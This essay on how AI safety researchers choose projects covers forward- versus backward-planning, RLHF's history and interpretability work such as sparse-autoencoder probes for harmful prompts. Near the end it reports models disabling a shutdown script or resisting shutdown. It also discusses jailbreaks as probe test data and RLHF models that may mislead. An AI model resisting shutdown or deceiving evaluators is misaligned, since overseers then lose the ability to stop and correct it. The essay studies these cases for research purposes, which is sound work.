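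This calculation depends heavily on how sure the team is that the other group will publish. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the group publishes after six months and a 20 per cent chance that it gives up, leaving the method undiscovered for five years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60, or 16.8 months, and the first team can expect to stop about 67 failures. That makes the popular project slightly better than the neglected one. People who dismiss work because "someone else would do it" need to be fairly confident that this would happen soon.

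Timing can matter more than the length of the delay. If a company is going to train a dangerous system in the next six months, having the method now could be worth far more than having it for several years afterwards. The other group also gains, because it can work on something else once it sees the published result. But if the first team chose the project because it was easy, the other group may well choose its next project for the same reason.

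One of Wentworth's readers objected that perhaps five people in Newton's time could have invented calculus, so two of them succeeding doesn't show that the discovery was inevitable. The same reader noted that Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about a year and a half after he and Alfred Russel Wallace first presented natural selection, and that nobody else seems to have published on the idea in between. Another reader thought that being first can decide which of several competing technologies everyone ends up using. Promoting a different fuel additive before lead became standard might have prevented a great deal of brain damage. A safety method that companies adopt early could shape later practice in the same way, even if a rival method was only months behind.

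If two teams would each have made a discovery without the other, neither has much counterfactual impact, although together they were responsible for all of it. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the teams might have arrived. The team that arrives first gets all the credit, and each team comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half. This seems a fairer way to give out prizes. But a researcher deciding what to do next, who knows that the other team will carry on regardless, should still count only the difference her own work would make.

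Easy experiments don't always get done quickly, either. Perez says that people often discuss a topic in alignment for a long time without anyone turning it into an experiment. In reply to his critic, he said that his approach makes sense only for someone who thinks that existing research programmes are promising and need more good work. When his work might duplicate another group's, he talks with them for half an hour and usually finds that they are working on a somewhat different problem. If the problem is exactly the same and the group has already made progress, he recommends joining the group or moving to another area.

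Wentworth suspects that most famous discoveries fail his test, but says he has never seen anyone check this systematically. Researchers are also poor judges of their own originality. One of Wentworth's readers had published a paper, thinking that only someone with his own unusual perspective would ever write it. Within two years somebody else had independently posted the same idea, with the same figures.

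### Starting from the bottleneck

Critics who think easy work is mostly unimportant or about to be done anyway advise finding the part of the problem that limits progress on the rest. The idea comes from manufacturing. A factory that makes 20 engines, 100 front axles and 600 wheels a day can finish only 20 cars. Raising wheel production to 1,000 a day would only add spare wheels, but one more engine would allow the factory to finish one more car.

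Wentworth applied this way of thinking to research in *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress...* (2025). A small contribution to a large problem helps only if it fits the eventual solution to the hardest part. Until someone has some idea of that solution, a researcher working on an easier part may be solving the wrong version of it.

Suppose a railway company wants to connect two cities on either side of a mountain range, and the difficult part is finding a pass. While the surveyors search, an impatient crew lays 30 kilometres of track across the plain towards the nearest mountains. The surveyors then find that the only usable pass is 80 kilometres to the north, so most of the track is useless, even though it is well built. The crew could have done work that would be useful whichever pass the surveyors found, such as building the station in the first city or learning to dig tunnels faster.

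An easy project can therefore be worthwhile if it would help with many different solutions. Wentworth also looks for work that is useful in this way, but among the hard parts of the problem. He says he generally works on obstacles that block many strategies, so that progress does not depend on one strategy being right. He still wants claims that researchers can test on many existing systems, along with theorems showing that the claims will hold for new kinds of system.

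Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that many fields advance through small improvements that fit together. If ten research groups each make some process 10 per cent more efficient, and their improvements multiply, the process becomes about 2.6 times as efficient. None of the groups needs to identify a central bottleneck or know what the finished process will look like.

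Wentworth and Greenblatt describe problems with different structures. In the car factory, the scarcest part limits output, so extra wheels don't increase it. In Greenblatt's case the contributions multiply, so improving any of them helps. The links in the earlier chain from a biological-risk evaluation to a safer decision also multiply, so a better test helped even though the company's willingness to act was a much weaker link.

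A multiplying chain behaves like the car factory only when one link is close to zero. If the company will never act on a bad result, a perfect evaluation prevents nothing. So the disagreement about AI safety is about whether some necessary part of the problem currently has almost no chance of being solved. Soares believes the sharp left turn is such a part, so in his view most other work resembles piling up wheels. Someone who thinks existing methods will probably keep working as models improve has good reason to make small improvements to them.

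The bottleneck argument also assumes that people can find the bottleneck. In a car factory, they can see unfinished cars pile up in front of it. AI safety has no equivalent signal, and experienced researchers disagree about what the bottleneck is. A person who picks the wrong one may do less good than a forward-chainer, because she has given up easier work for a hard problem that was not limiting progress.

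### Work that also makes AI more capable

Some critics think forward-chaining can do harm as well as waste effort. Research with fast feedback usually involves getting current models to do something better, which AI companies want for commercial reasons. A researcher who keeps extending whatever works may therefore speed up the arrival of the dangerous systems she is trying to prepare for.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an AI assistant that helps a safety team with its hardest alignment problems could probably also help the rest of the company build more powerful systems. Building an aligned system is likely to be much harder than building an unaligned one, so it would be surprising if the assistant helped safety more than it helped capabilities. The essay says such a tool could still do more good than harm, depending on which parts of alignment are difficult, but that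 it is hard to see how.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main test case, because it began as safety research and became a standard part of commercial AI. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, about 900 times. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, as are most things people want from AI. Five years later, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

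Critics argue that RLHF helped turn language models into a profitable product, which drew investment and left less time to solve the remaining problems. They also say RLHF makes models appear well behaved without showing that their goals are safe. A model trained on human approval learns to produce answers that people approve of, which may include answers that mislead them.

In a 2023 essay, Christiano stood by his reasons for working on RLHF. He argued that researchers needed a basic way of training AI on human judgements before they could study the harder problem of supervising systems that people do not fully understand. He thought the direct effect on AI progress was small, because companies could get much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and because the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. Holding it back might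 also have made AI suddenly more useful later, when companies adopted it. But he warned against assuming that progress in RLHF was automatically progress in alignment.

He argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If it would have arrived a year later without him, he is responsible for only a year's worth of both the harm and the good. His defence therefore depends on what people did with that year. The work may have been worth it, even though it sped up commercial AI a little, if safety researchers used the year to make progress on supervision that they could not have made otherwise, but probably not if they mostly made chatbots more pleasant to use.

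The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. One sceptic on LessWrong says he is confused about whether RLHF was good, bad or roughly neutral, and feels the same about evaluations and almost all governance work. He thinks engineering work of this kind can reduce the danger only if people get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. Someone replied that nearly any action might turn out to be harmful, including giving money to charity. That is true, but the possible harm from RLHF has a specific mechanism, so a researcher can estimate it and compare it with the benefit.

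RLHF does not fit the charge of drift very well. It had a large effect, whether good or bad, and it did not come from pure forward-chaining, since Christiano had a plan for how it would lead to better supervision. Its history shows that work with a good safety rationale can have its largest effects in ways the rationale leaves out. A forward-chainer faces more of this risk because she often starts without a rationale, and the people who encourage her may want better products.

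### How a researcher can notice drift

Drift is hard for researchers to notice in their own work because each step looks like progress. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists questions that Dane Sherburn, a former scholar in the SERI MATS training programme, uses to compare projects. Several also work as checks on a project already under way.

One question is whether he can tell a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. Better still, he suggests, a researcher can estimate the reduction in "microdooms", where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Suppose a monitoring method would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms, if companies adopted it in time. If there is a 5 per cent chance of adoption, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody else would have developed the method in time, the expected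 reduction is about 10 microdooms. These numbers are guesses, but writing them down shows which guess the project depends on. If a researcher still cannot suggest a figure for adoption after six months on a project, she has probably not thought about who would use it.

Another of Sherburn's checks is to imagine the possible results and ask whether any of them would change his mind. This is especially useful for follow-up experiments. A researcher who has tested her method on four models may want to test it on a fifth because the code is ready. If she already expects it to work, and wouldn't change her plans if it failed, the fifth test is probably busywork.

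She should also be suspicious if her reasons for the project keep changing while the work stays the same. Changing the purpose once can be sensible, since an experiment may turn out to be useful for something unexpected. But if a project was first going to detect deception, then improve evaluations, and is now supposed to "build the field", she may just be looking for a reason to continue. Rereading the original two-page proposal every few months makes these changes easier to spot.

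Praise from colleagues who do similar work is weak evidence that the whole area matters, so at least one of her reviewers should be someone who doubts that it does. She should be able to name the other groups that might produce the same result and say roughly when they would finish. She should also check who has used her earlier work. If product teams have adopted it and safety teams have not, her research may be having a real effect that differs from the one she intended.

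## The charge against backchaining: paralysis and speculative plans

A backchainer can spend months on a careful plan that becomes useless when one assumption turns out to be false. She is reasoning about events years away and technology that doesn't exist yet, and she has few chances to check her reasoning. Critics say that long plans rarely work, that they lock in people's current beliefs, and that the greatest scientific discoveries came from people who had no such plan. They also say that searching for the best plan keeps beginners from starting any research.

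### Long chains usually break

If a plan has six steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, all six succeed about 12 per cent of the time. A planner who looks at the steps one by one may think each will probably succeed and not notice that the whole plan will probably fail.

A second complete plan, with six independent steps of its own, raises the chance that at least one plan works to about 22 per cent. The same amount of extra work helps far more if she uses it to find a second way to complete each step of the first plan. A step then fails only if both ways fail, which happens 9 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds about 57 per cent of the time. One failure in each of two separate plans is enough to ruin both, whereas a chain with a backup at every step can survive several failures.

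These figures assume that the routes fail independently. If every route relies on an AI company listening to its safety staff, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it will, adding backups for other steps cannot raise the overall chance of success above 50 per cent.

Multiplying the steps' chances as if they were independent can also make a plan look worse than it is, because steps often succeed together. A company that takes one warning seriously will probably take the next one seriously too. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance, and each later step has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have worked, a six-step plan succeeds about 41 per cent of the time. The number of steps also depends on how somebody writes the plan down. Three steps at 70 per cent give 34 per cent. A critic who splits each step in two and gives every half 70 per cent will get 12 per cent, though the plan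 is the same. Each half should have about an 84 per cent chance, so that the two together still come to 70 per cent.

This arithmetic also applies to forward-chaining. A forward-chainer's work reduces danger only if a series of later events happens, but she hasn't listed them. Long odds are a problem for backchaining in particular only when a planner treats her chain as a forecast and commits entirely to it.

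Defenders reply that people write a specific story, like the one that ended in a job testing models for biological risk, so that others can criticise it. An unlikely story can expose a weak link as well as a likely one can. This is a good reason to write the story, but someone who then takes the job still risks a few years of her life on it. She can reduce the risk by asking, for each link, whether her work would keep some value if that link failed. For example, if the company ignores its evaluators, her test is still useful if a regulator could also run it, but not if it only works with the company's private tools.

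Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, would rather not rely on a chain of steps at all. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* he describes a set of measures, any of which might be useful, instead of a single plan. He favours measures that help a little if they partly succeed, help a lot if they fully succeed, and still help if people badly neglect the others. The field can try several and do more of what works, and he thinks most people can reasonably choose among them by personal fit.

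The benefits of measures like these add up, whereas a chain's chance of success is the product of the chances of its links. Six measures that each have a 70 per cent chance of removing a tenth of the danger would remove 42 per cent of it on average. If the same six were useless unless all of them succeeded, they would remove 60 per cent of the danger about 12 per cent of the time, or 7 per cent on average. The first figure assumes that the danger can be reduced a tenth at a time. Soares would reject that assumption, because he expects most current methods to fail together at the sharp left turn.

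People trying to prevent a catastrophe have reason to follow several routes at once, because the hundredth researcher on one route usually adds less than the fifth on another. This is sometimes compared to an investor spreading her money, but the comparison is misleading. An investor accepts a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one, while people trying to prevent a catastrophe just want the lowest total risk.

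### Plans built on today's understanding

In *AI safety content you could create*, Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reported that he had spent several weeks looking for plans that covered the whole problem of AI safety. He wanted them to include the major hurdles that come after "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He concluded that there were no very clear and well-publicised plans, or even very plausible stories, for how things would go well.

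Jones saw this as a gap that somebody should fill. Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician who works on AI safety, replied in January 2025 that nobody should expect to fill it, because researchers have very little idea what human-level AI will look like, how it will be misaligned, or which parts of checking it will be hard. Anyone who tries to make a complete plan anyway can draw only on current ideas, in a field whose ideas change within months. Vaintrob called this a streetlight effect, the same fault that critics find in forward-chaining.

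Vaintrob compared the planners to a woman in a folktale who sees an axe hanging in her cottage and despairs, because if she ever has a son, he might walk under it and be killed. He argued that researchers would do better to look closely at one problem that already seems interesting than to try to predict every future problem. He wanted them to collect a variety of rough pictures of how AI might develop, think about how these fit with governments and industry, and otherwise concentrate on understanding more. Someone studying creativity in image-generating models, for example, shouldn't need to explain in advance how that work will save the world. He accepted, though, that some research is too abstract to matter, and he saw value in planning where present knowledge will probably last, such as on how AI will interact with government.

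The history of the field gives his worry some support. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside argue that the safety community spent too much of its early effort on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The plan seemed sound because reinforcement learning looked like the most promising path to human-level AI and was "strictly more general" than the alternatives. But most machine-learning researchers were making faster progress with other kinds of deep learning, which few safety researchers were studying. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how companies train language models, so the early focus on it looks better now than when Hendrycks and Woodside criticised it, and someone planning around these trends would have had to change plans twice.

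Experts also disagree about the assumptions any such plan starts from. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 of them about how human-level AI will arrive, what might go wrong and what the safety community should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected. A complete plan has to start by taking a side on each of these questions.

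Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, replied to Vaintrob. He agreed that real plans will not cover every step from start to finish, and that the community has an unhelpful taste for tidy solutions. But he endorsed the saying that "plans are worthless, but planning is essential". He thought a researcher should have a clear story about how her work fits into something that solves the hard parts of the problem, and that most people had no such story. He plans up to the next round of results, then plans the rest of the project as concretely as he can, assuming those results bring no major surprise. He also pictures the later steps by which the finished project would do some good. He expects to change course, but thinks that people who never picture how the pieces fit together are likely to waste effort in predictable ways. He wanted plans to work forward through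 achievable goals as well as backward from the problem.

Vaintrob replied that he and Arnold largely agreed. He was objecting to people who concluded that researchers should simply try harder to plan everything in advance. The two still differ on how much a researcher needs to work out before she begins. Arnold wants her to picture concretely how the work could help, while Vaintrob would let her start with a promising question and a reasonable hope that the answer will be useful.

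Jones's search ended closer to Vaintrob's position than it began. Over more than 100 hours that January, he read more than 50 plans and interviewed more than ten researchers. The result, which BlueDot Impact published and updated in June 2025, is a list of broad routes rather than a plan. The routes include an international project to build AI safely, agreements not to build dangerous systems, sabotage and threats between states, and stronger defences for society. Another is to "muddle through" by doing many useful things at once, and one combines the others.

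The list also explains why combining routes may work better than following only one. To use invented numbers, if deterrence stopped 90 per cent of dangerous projects and society could withstand 80 per cent of the rest, only 2 per cent of all dangerous projects would cause a disaster. Each route also needs different people, such as engineers, diplomats or entrepreneurs, so following several uses more of the available talent.

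### Planning a puzzle without touching it

Vaintrob and Arnold were partly arguing about a puzzle game. In *Baba Is You*, a player moves a character around a grid and pushes blocks, some of which carry the words that make up the rules of the level. People normally learn how a level works by pushing things and seeing what happens. Arnold took this away. He published the instructions as *Exercise*, and they run roughly as follows:

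- Study a level you have not played, without moving.
- Write a complete plan for solving it. For any unfamiliar object, make two or three guesses about what it does.
- Give each step a probability, and list the ways it might surprise you.
- Carry out the plan. If it fails, make a new one, and after three serious attempts play however you like.

The exercise takes two or three hours. Arnold accepts that experimenting is usually better than reasoning from first principles, but he designed the exercise for problems where experiments are slow, noisy or too dangerous to repeat. He worried that newcomers to alignment were choosing interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or evaluations mainly because those fields offer some feedback, and he wanted to train people for work that offers little.

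In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, he describes three junior alignment researchers who each did the exercise alone with him. Each looked at a hard level and said it seemed impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. Each gave the assumption about a 70 per cent chance of being true, tried the plan and failed. They then found a new assumption, gave it about 70 per cent again, and failed again. After three rounds each, all nine predictions had been wrong. The only sign of learning was that one of them lowered an estimate to 60 per cent.

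If those estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 30,000. The players' record is slightly better than it sounds, because those who were new to the game had already solved its first couple of levels by the same method. But those levels are easy and exist mainly to teach the rules.

A later group included more experienced people, several of them more pessimistic, and Arnold thought it did better overall. One person solved the level with the first plan, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50 per cent chance of working. Bob had expected surprises, but not the ones that came, and left unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all.

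The first group's mistake is especially dangerous in backchaining. A person who works back from a goal reaches a condition that must hold for her plan to work, and if she can see no other route, she has a strong motive to believe that it holds. The players went from "this must be true or the level is impossible" to "this is probably true" without learning anything new about the level. In a long chain, such errors compound. If a planner gives each of six steps a 70 per cent chance of success when the right figure is 40, she will put the chance of the whole plan at 12 per cent when it is really 0.4 per cent.

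Arnold still drew a lesson in favour of working backward. In these levels, the objects that are easiest to move often give the player more options, but not the ones needed to win, so it is often faster to work backward from the winning position. He concluded that researchers should practise planning and learn how far to trust their own estimates. He has more hope for researchers who list their basic assumptions, ask what they would do if these were wrong, and learn from mentors who disagree with one another.

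Vaintrob thought the better lesson was to avoid having to solve a complex problem on the first try. If planning without feedback goes this badly in a small puzzle, it will go worse with advanced AI, so it makes sense to arrange for more chances to learn. He would give up on scenarios in which researchers gain no new insight before somebody builds human-level AI.

The results fit both lessons. Every player had to plan without experimenting, so there was no comparison group. A better test would let half the players make ten free moves before writing their plans. Vaintrob's advice would look stronger if those moves helped a great deal, and Arnold's would if they mostly drew players towards the red herrings. Arnold himself warns that a puzzle differs from research. Its designer has given it a solution and made it more counterintuitive than most real problems, but the player can also tell clearly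 when she has won.

They also disagree about what could replace long plans. Vaintrob, who played competitive chess at school, noticed that children's clubs emphasize planning moves entirely in one's head, while strong players in friendly games move the pieces around to show each other ideas. He thinks science advances mainly through better intuitions, which people develop by trying things. Arnold agrees that researchers develop good taste within a field through trial and error, but he doubts that it carries over to a new field. Nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, so nobody has had feedback on which intuitions about that problem are good. Arnold thinks this should worry experimenters and policy advocates as much as theorists.

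### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo makes a different objection, that backchaining steers people away from important science. He was replying to the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which explained in late 2025 that it now chose its work largely by asking how it would help advanced AI go well. Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to give in advance a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs. Newton could not have predicted how understanding mechanics would change the world, nor could Darwin have predicted this for evolution, especially before they had the theories. Requiring them to consider only plans likely to pay off within ten years would have made things worse. A commenter in an earlier debate about interpretability made the same point about electricity, whose uses nobody could have described before people knew how it worked.

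The examples are true, but people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, with the same curiosity and talent, and it led nowhere. To know whether a researcher should follow her curiosity, we would need to count the forgotten projects too.

If 10 of 10,000 projects chosen out of curiosity led to a breakthrough, and 5 of 1,000 chosen by working back from a goal did, curiosity would account for two thirds of the breakthroughs and most of the examples in a history of science. But a planned project would have been five times as likely to produce one. Unplanned projects would still be worth more on average if their breakthroughs were, say, ten times as valuable. Ngo's argument depends on both the success rate and the value, and famous examples don't show either. Studies that trace the origins of finished innovations have the same gap, because they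 leave out the work that came to nothing.

Newton and Darwin also had direction in their work. In 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley asked Newton what path a planet would follow if the Sun's pull weakened with the square of the distance, and Newton's answer grew into the *Principia*. Newton had no theory of how mechanics would change society, but he worked back from a question that astronomers already thought important. A safety researcher can also work back from a question, such as why models deceive people. She may be able to say why the question matters and what would count as an answer without knowing how the answer would be used.

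Another commenter agreed that curiosity drives science, but pointed out that it also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had wanted to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to build ever larger models and chase measurable results. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to construct afterwards. The commenter also argued that the world now changes too quickly for people to rely on curiosity and good habits, and that a consistently good strategy takes a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, but conceded that people are very bad at this reasoning. Ngo took this as a reason to prefer strategies that need less of it, and the players' record in *Baba Is You* supports him on this point.

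Scott Garrabrant makes a more modest case for curiosity in *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), from MIRI, the institute where Soares works. His subject is embedded agency, the puzzle of how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent. Standard theories of rational choice treat the agent as outside the world, like a player outside a video game. Garrabrant says he is mostly not trying to connect each puzzle directly to a particular way that AI could fail. For instance, he does not imagine that a future system will cause harm by being "too Bayesian", meaning too faithful to the standard theory of how to update beliefs.

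His broader reason is that the basic concepts people use to think about agents seem to be wrong, and developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts will be in a bad position. He also doubts that the rest of the field will fix the concepts by default, because it is possible to build a mind without understanding it, as evolution did. So MIRI did have a theory of change, though a short and vague one, and curiosity isn't the ultimate reason for the work. Garrabrant values curiosity as a habit of mind. Curious people return to whatever confuses them and recheck their assumptions, while people who think only about impact are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a firm conclusion sooner, as the first three *Baba Is You* players did.

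On his defence, however, no puzzle is supposed to connect to a particular danger, so it is hard to tell when the research has failed. Somebody who is clearing up basic confusions can go on finding them for an entire career without the clear negative result an engineer can get when her method doesn't prevent the kind of deception it was meant to prevent.

### Influence that follows no single chain

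Hendrycks and Woodside object to the chain of reasoning itself. They regard AI research as a complex system, with so many interacting parts that nobody can understand the whole by studying each part separately. They argue that people who ask how a project directly reduces the risk of catastrophe favour projects whose effects they can trace in a few steps and ideas they can explain quickly to a newcomer. These people tend to overlook factors that influence many things a little.

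Their main example is safety culture, the degree to which people in an organisation take danger seriously in their everyday work. Engineers used to explain an accident by tracing a chain of events back to a root cause, but in many industries they now look for the conditions that made it more likely. Nancy Leveson, an expert on dangerous technologies, considers safety culture the most important of these to fix. Hendrycks and Woodside think the same holds for AI, and that the way to improve the culture is to give researchers interesting, well-defined safety problems, along with funding, workshops and prizes. Nobody can run a randomised trial to test whether this prevents extinction, so they suggest relying on factors that have helped repeatedly in other high-risk fields.

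If a backchainer raises one step's chance of success in the six-step plan from 70 to 90 per cent, the whole plan's chance rises from about 12 to 15 per cent. If a better safety culture raises every step from 70 to just 75 per cent, the plan's chance rises to about 18 per cent. A backchainer looking for the weakest step might miss the second option because it barely improves any single step.

She could still find it by working backward if she drew several chains and looked for what they had in common. In the biological-risk evaluation, the weakest assumption was that the company would act on a bad result, and a company with a good safety culture is more likely to act. So the complex-systems argument is a much stronger objection to following one chain than to starting from the outcome. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves say that researchers still need to understand how their work leads to its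 effects, directly or indirectly. They also warn that work drifts more easily when it is less closely connected to its purpose, especially if the people doing it never cared about that purpose. A researcher could give "it improves the culture" as a reason for almost any project.

### Planning instead of starting

The paralysis charge is that planning can keep a researcher from starting work. Perez says he has seen many junior alignment researchers spend a month reading about alignment, with the community's encouragement. There is a lot to read, and much of it criticises particular research directions. A newcomer finds a promising idea, then reads a persuasive critique of it, and decides she needs another month or even three to work out what to do. Reading feels like progress, so she may not notice that she is stuck. Perez would rather she spent an hour training a small model on something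 plausible and improved the direction as she went. He himself once spent a month reading and thinking before he chose a project.

Experienced planners get stuck as well. BlueDot Impact describes someone who tries to plan for the whole field and faces an empty document. If she starts by researching whatever comes to mind, she may have a long page of notes two weeks later and be just as confused.

Whether three months of reading is too long depends on how much time a researcher has and how easily she can switch projects. Suppose she has two years to work on one project, and a 20 per cent chance of picking one that matters if she starts today. If she reads for three months first, she has 21 months left, so the reading only has to raise her chance to 23 per cent to be worthwhile. On a six-month placement, it would have to double her chance to 40 per cent. If she can drop a bad project after a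 few weeks, as Perez does, she loses little by starting early and reading in the evenings.

Other people in the field describe the opposite problem. Arnold thinks too few researchers ask how their work would help solve the hard parts. Another person spoke to about 30 people working on AI and found that they didn't agree on a comprehensive plan, and that many were doing impressive work without thinking about how it fitted into one. These accounts can all be true, because a newcomer who spends three months reading critiques may never have tried to work back from an outcome. She may be stuck because she is looking for a direction nobody has criticised, which doesn't exist in this field.

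All of this evidence is anecdotal, and the beginners Perez meets are those who want to work with him. A training programme could test his advice by randomly assigning half of its participants to run an experiment in the first week and the other half to spend the first month reading and planning. The assignment would have to be random because people who choose to read longest may have picked the hardest problems. A year later, reviewers who did not know which group each person had been in could judge how much the projects mattered. The programme should also count the people who never finished a project.

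## A test case: interpretability research

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying the numbers inside it. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Programmers don't decide what these numbers stand for, so researchers have to work it out after training. The most ambitious researchers hope to reverse-engineer whole models and understand every part.

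Interpretability research is a good test of the two methods because it grew largely out of curiosity and achievable results, while people disagreed about how it would make AI safer. It went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, once listed 20 ways it might help. Such a long list could mean that the work is useful for many things, or that people were still looking for a reason to do it.

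### The 2023 challenge

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it. He had given a talk about the risks of AI, followed by a presentation on interpretability, and somebody in the audience asked what the point of the research was. His main arguments were:

- Finding a worrying concept inside a model doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A model with a part that responds to pictures of guns may simply be good at recognising guns. The danger lies in what a model can do with all its parts together.
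- Detecting deception was far out of reach. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability technology, of which only the top two would help against deception, and the field had reached the second.
- Other methods would usually do the job better. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would probably have done so by prompting the model and reading its answers.
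- Successful interpretability could help companies build more capable AI.

He also complained that researchers had studied one well-known mechanism, which lets a model continue a repeated pattern, because it was easy to study. This is another example of the streetlight effect. Richard Ngo replied that such criticism was the wrong way to reason about new science, and his reply was an early version of his argument from Newton and Darwin.

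Defenders could point to practical results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) lists several, including a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a record-setting image classifier, and new language-model designs inspired by the pattern-copying mechanism. These examples show that interpretability has practical uses, but most of them made AI more capable, which is the harm Charbel-Raphaël worried about.

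### What sparse autoencoders do

By 2024 much of the field was working on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A layer of a model uses only a few thousand numbers to represent far more concepts, so each number contributes to many concepts and means little by itself. An SAE is a second network that tries to reconstruct those numbers by combining only a few entries from a much larger dictionary, which may have 131,000 entries.

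Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the list accurately and for using few entries. It doesn't specify what the entries should mean, so researchers look at the text that activates each entry and suggest a label. For the question "How do I pick a lock?", the active entries might be labelled "question", "locks" and "crime". If the labels are right, a person can read three words instead of thousands of numbers.

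This gave researchers a convenient way to measure progress, by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations with a given number of entries. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. But in his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year. The scores were improving, but nobody knew what a better score would let them do.

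### The test that SAEs failed

The team then tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting users who were asking a model for something harmful (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*).

The researchers compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and it learns the weights from labelled examples. The SAE version worked the same way but could use only one or a few dictionary entries. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

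The team expected the SAE version to do better on the unfamiliar prompts because a few meaningful concepts should still apply when the prompts change, whereas a linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

The opposite happened. The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 entries fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

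Another comparison suggested that this was partly because the SAE had thrown away information that mattered for the task. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05. It would therefore rank about 5 pairs in 100 wrongly, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

SAEs did help with the experiment by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Every question in the data was harmless, so a probe could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team removed such clues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

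This was only one task, and Smith and colleagues cautioned that harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. They gave more weight to several negative results taken together. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find accidental clues like the question marks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly fooled the researchers, then disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

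The DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs. Nanda says they are good for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but simpler methods work better when they do.

The team did this work because a readable version of any activation would make many other tasks easier. But for months it had no way to check whether better scores were bringing that goal closer. Someone backchaining can make the same mistake, so it would be too simple to call this forward-chaining that drifted.

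### The pragmatic method

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the team changed its approach. It no longer aims at complete reverse-engineering, and Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of that hope "probably dead". For a project with a definite goal, the new method runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with a theory of change for how the work could help advanced AI go well.
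2. Choose a stepping-stone goal on that route, which the team calls a North Star.
3. Find a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. Success on it should make them believe they are closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.
4. Check that the problem suits the team's comparative advantage.
5. Try the simplest methods first, and invent new ones only when those fail.

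Interpretability researchers know how to read and change a model's activations, and have practice testing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The team wants them to use these skills wherever the skills are useful, even if the resulting work no longer looks like interpretability.

The fifth step can make the specialist tools unnecessary. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-protection. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there without looking at its activations, much as Charbel-Raphaël would have predicted. Some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally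 resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

### A worked example: models that recognise tests

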